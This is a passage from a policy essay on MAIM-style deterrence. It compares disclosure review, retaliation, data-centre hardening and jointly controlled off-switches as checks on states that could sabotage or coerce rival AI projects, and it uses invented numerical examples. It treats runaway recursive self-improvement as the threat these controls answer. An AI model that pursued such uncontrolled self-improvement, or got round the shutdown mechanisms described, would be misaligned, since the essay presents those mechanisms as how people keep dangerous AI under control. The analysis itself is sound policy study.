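3. If the board favours disclosure, an agency tells the manufacturer, normally within seven working days.
4. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The rules favour disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding reason for secrecy. The first public figures, for 2023, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 10 it had kept secret after earlier reviews. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39 were nearly all the flaws it knew about or a small fraction.

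This process limits the most transferable part of an arsenal, the exploits for common software. If the NSA had disclosed EternalBlue earlier, Windows users would have had years rather than weeks to install the update before criminals and hostile states had the exploit. But disclosure also takes away a tool the holder might have used against a dangerous recursion, so the board has to give up some of the holder's legitimate power to reduce its power to do harm elsewhere.

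The review process has exceptions. A contract with the seller of an exploit can keep the flaw out of review. The rules also exclude the misuse of a product's ordinary features, which is how Stuxnet took control of industrial equipment, so tools for attacking power stations and cooling systems may escape review. A remote off-switch also falls outside the process because it isn't a flaw.

AI could also overwhelm the board. The board can discuss a few dozen flaws a year with some care, but Anthropic's partners reported 129,000 in about four months. If agencies found flaws at anything like that rate, they would need a general rule, such as disclosing everything except flaws in a short list of foreign products, and how well that rule restrained them would depend on who wrote the list.

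### Retaliation and hardened defences

Rivals that can retaliate don't have to rely on the holder's restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was gaining a decisive advantage, but doubts that they would do so over AI, partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. That should make a careful government hesitate, though it also makes an attack by a careless one more dangerous.

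Barnett and Scher observe that past sabotage has typically occurred during wartime. Stuxnet and the interference with North Korea's missile tests are exceptions, but neither victim could do comparable harm to the United States. This suggests that the threat of retaliation deters attacks on equals much more than attacks on weaker states.

Retaliation also depends on knowing whom to punish, and a state that makes a new demand cannot stay anonymous. Fear of retaliation should therefore deter a state from making a new demand more than it deters secret sabotage. But a small country may know who is threatening it and still be unable to do anything about it.

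A potential victim can also make attacks less likely to work, which is the most dependable protection against abuse because it doesn't require the holder to be honest, law-abiding or afraid. It also defeats the deterrent on which MAIM relies, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose A's attack on B's main data centre has an 80% chance of working, and B can reduce this to 10% by hardening the site. Losing the data centre would cost B 100. B also wants to run a superintelligence project there, which costs 50 and would be worth 200 if A's attack failed. A will certainly attack if B goes ahead with the project or refuses a demand.

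| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Most that B should concede in a tariff dispute | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| B's expected gain from the superintelligence project, less the expected loss of the data centre | 0.2 × 200 − 50 − 0.8 × 100 = −90 | 0.9 × 200 − 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 120 |

Hardening frees B from most of the blackmail and means that B should pursue a project it would otherwise have abandoned. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues favour understandings against fortifying AI data centres, and why Delaney's advice depends on people's aims. Delaney advises those who prefer MAIM to avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into AI projects and disrupt them without missiles, but advises those who would rather the United States win the race to harden data centres early, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation.

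B could partly protect itself from coercion by hardening its ports, power grid, hospitals and ordinary data centres. A would then have far fewer new targets to threaten, and MAIM in its narrow form would be no weaker, because it needs only the most dangerous AI projects to stay exposed. But A could still make a new demand about the exposed site. A would also lose the broader threats at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, which it might need against a determined rival. Hardening only the ordinary data centres would be difficult in practice, because companies often train new models and serve customers from the same data centres.

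### Sharing the off-switch

If no single state can be trusted with the power to stop AI projects, several could hold it together. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest off-switches under joint control, but if only the United States and China share control, there is little middle ground between requiring both to agree to a shutdown and letting either order one alone. The first rule would let China protect its own project by refusing, and the second would let either state abuse the switch.

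When a larger group shares control, it can choose how many members must agree to a shutdown. A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign AI deterrence would concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few monitored sites under an international organization. Roughly 30% of the member states could trigger a shutdown, though the threshold might be set higher. The threshold is meant to be low enough that a group of friendly governments can't shield a dangerous project, but high enough that one state or a handful of states can't misuse the shutdown power.

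Whether 30% achieves both aims depends on the membership. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of ten member states has a 60% chance of voting to stop a dangerous project and a 20% chance of voting to stop a harmless one whose owner a powerful state wants to pressure. The table shows the results if members decide independently.

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of shutting down a harmless one |
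|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 of 10 | 99% | 32% |
| 5 of 10 | 83% | 3% |
| 7 of 10 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

With ten members, a 30% voting threshold catches nearly every dangerous project but permits abuse about a third of the time. With 100 members and the same voting habits, the chance of abuse falls to about 1%, and a dangerous project almost never escapes. A large membership therefore helps a great deal, but only if governments decide independently. Allies often vote together, and in a group of 100, a state that can pressure 29 others has enough votes.

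Mistaken shutdowns do less harm if members can quickly restore service, and this favours a low threshold for ordering them. Wrongly shutting down a project for a day might cost a few million dollars, while failing to detect recursive self-improvement might be catastrophic. But a coercer could use even short interruptions as a warning, so the members would also need a rule against repeating them without new evidence.

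Under the proposal, states with missiles would keep the ability to destroy the shared data centres on their own as a last resort, partly as protection in case someone captured the organization. That is a sensible precaution against a tyrannical institution, but it leaves the most powerful members with the same means of coercion they had before.

### How the constraints compare

The table rates each constraint by how far it would stop a holder that wanted to misuse its power, rather than one that made a mistake.

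| Constraint | Whom it binds | Against a changed target | Against a changed demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on force | Every state, though great powers can veto enforcement | Covers missiles and destructive cyberattacks on almost any target | Covers threats of such attacks, but is weakly enforced |
| Ban on coercive intervention | Every state, with the same weakness | Little effect, since it concerns the victim's choices | Broad on paper, but probably forbids MAIM's original demand too |
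| US approval and notice | American officials | Weak: larger attacks may need higher approval | Almost none, because a threat is not an operation |
| Target restriction | People who cannot change the code | None against a holder who can rewrite it | None |
| Disclosing flaws | American agencies | Moderate for common software, little for industrial equipment | Indirect: the holder has fewer weapons to threaten with |
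| Retaliation | Holders whose victims can hit back | Strong between nuclear powers, weak against small states | Stronger than against secret sabotage, since the holder must reveal itself |
| Hardening | Any attacker | Strong wherever the victim can afford it | Strong, but hardening the AI project also defeats the deterrent |
| Shared off-switch | Members, and only for that switch | Strong: it works only on equipment fitted with it | Depends on the threshold and on how independently members vote |
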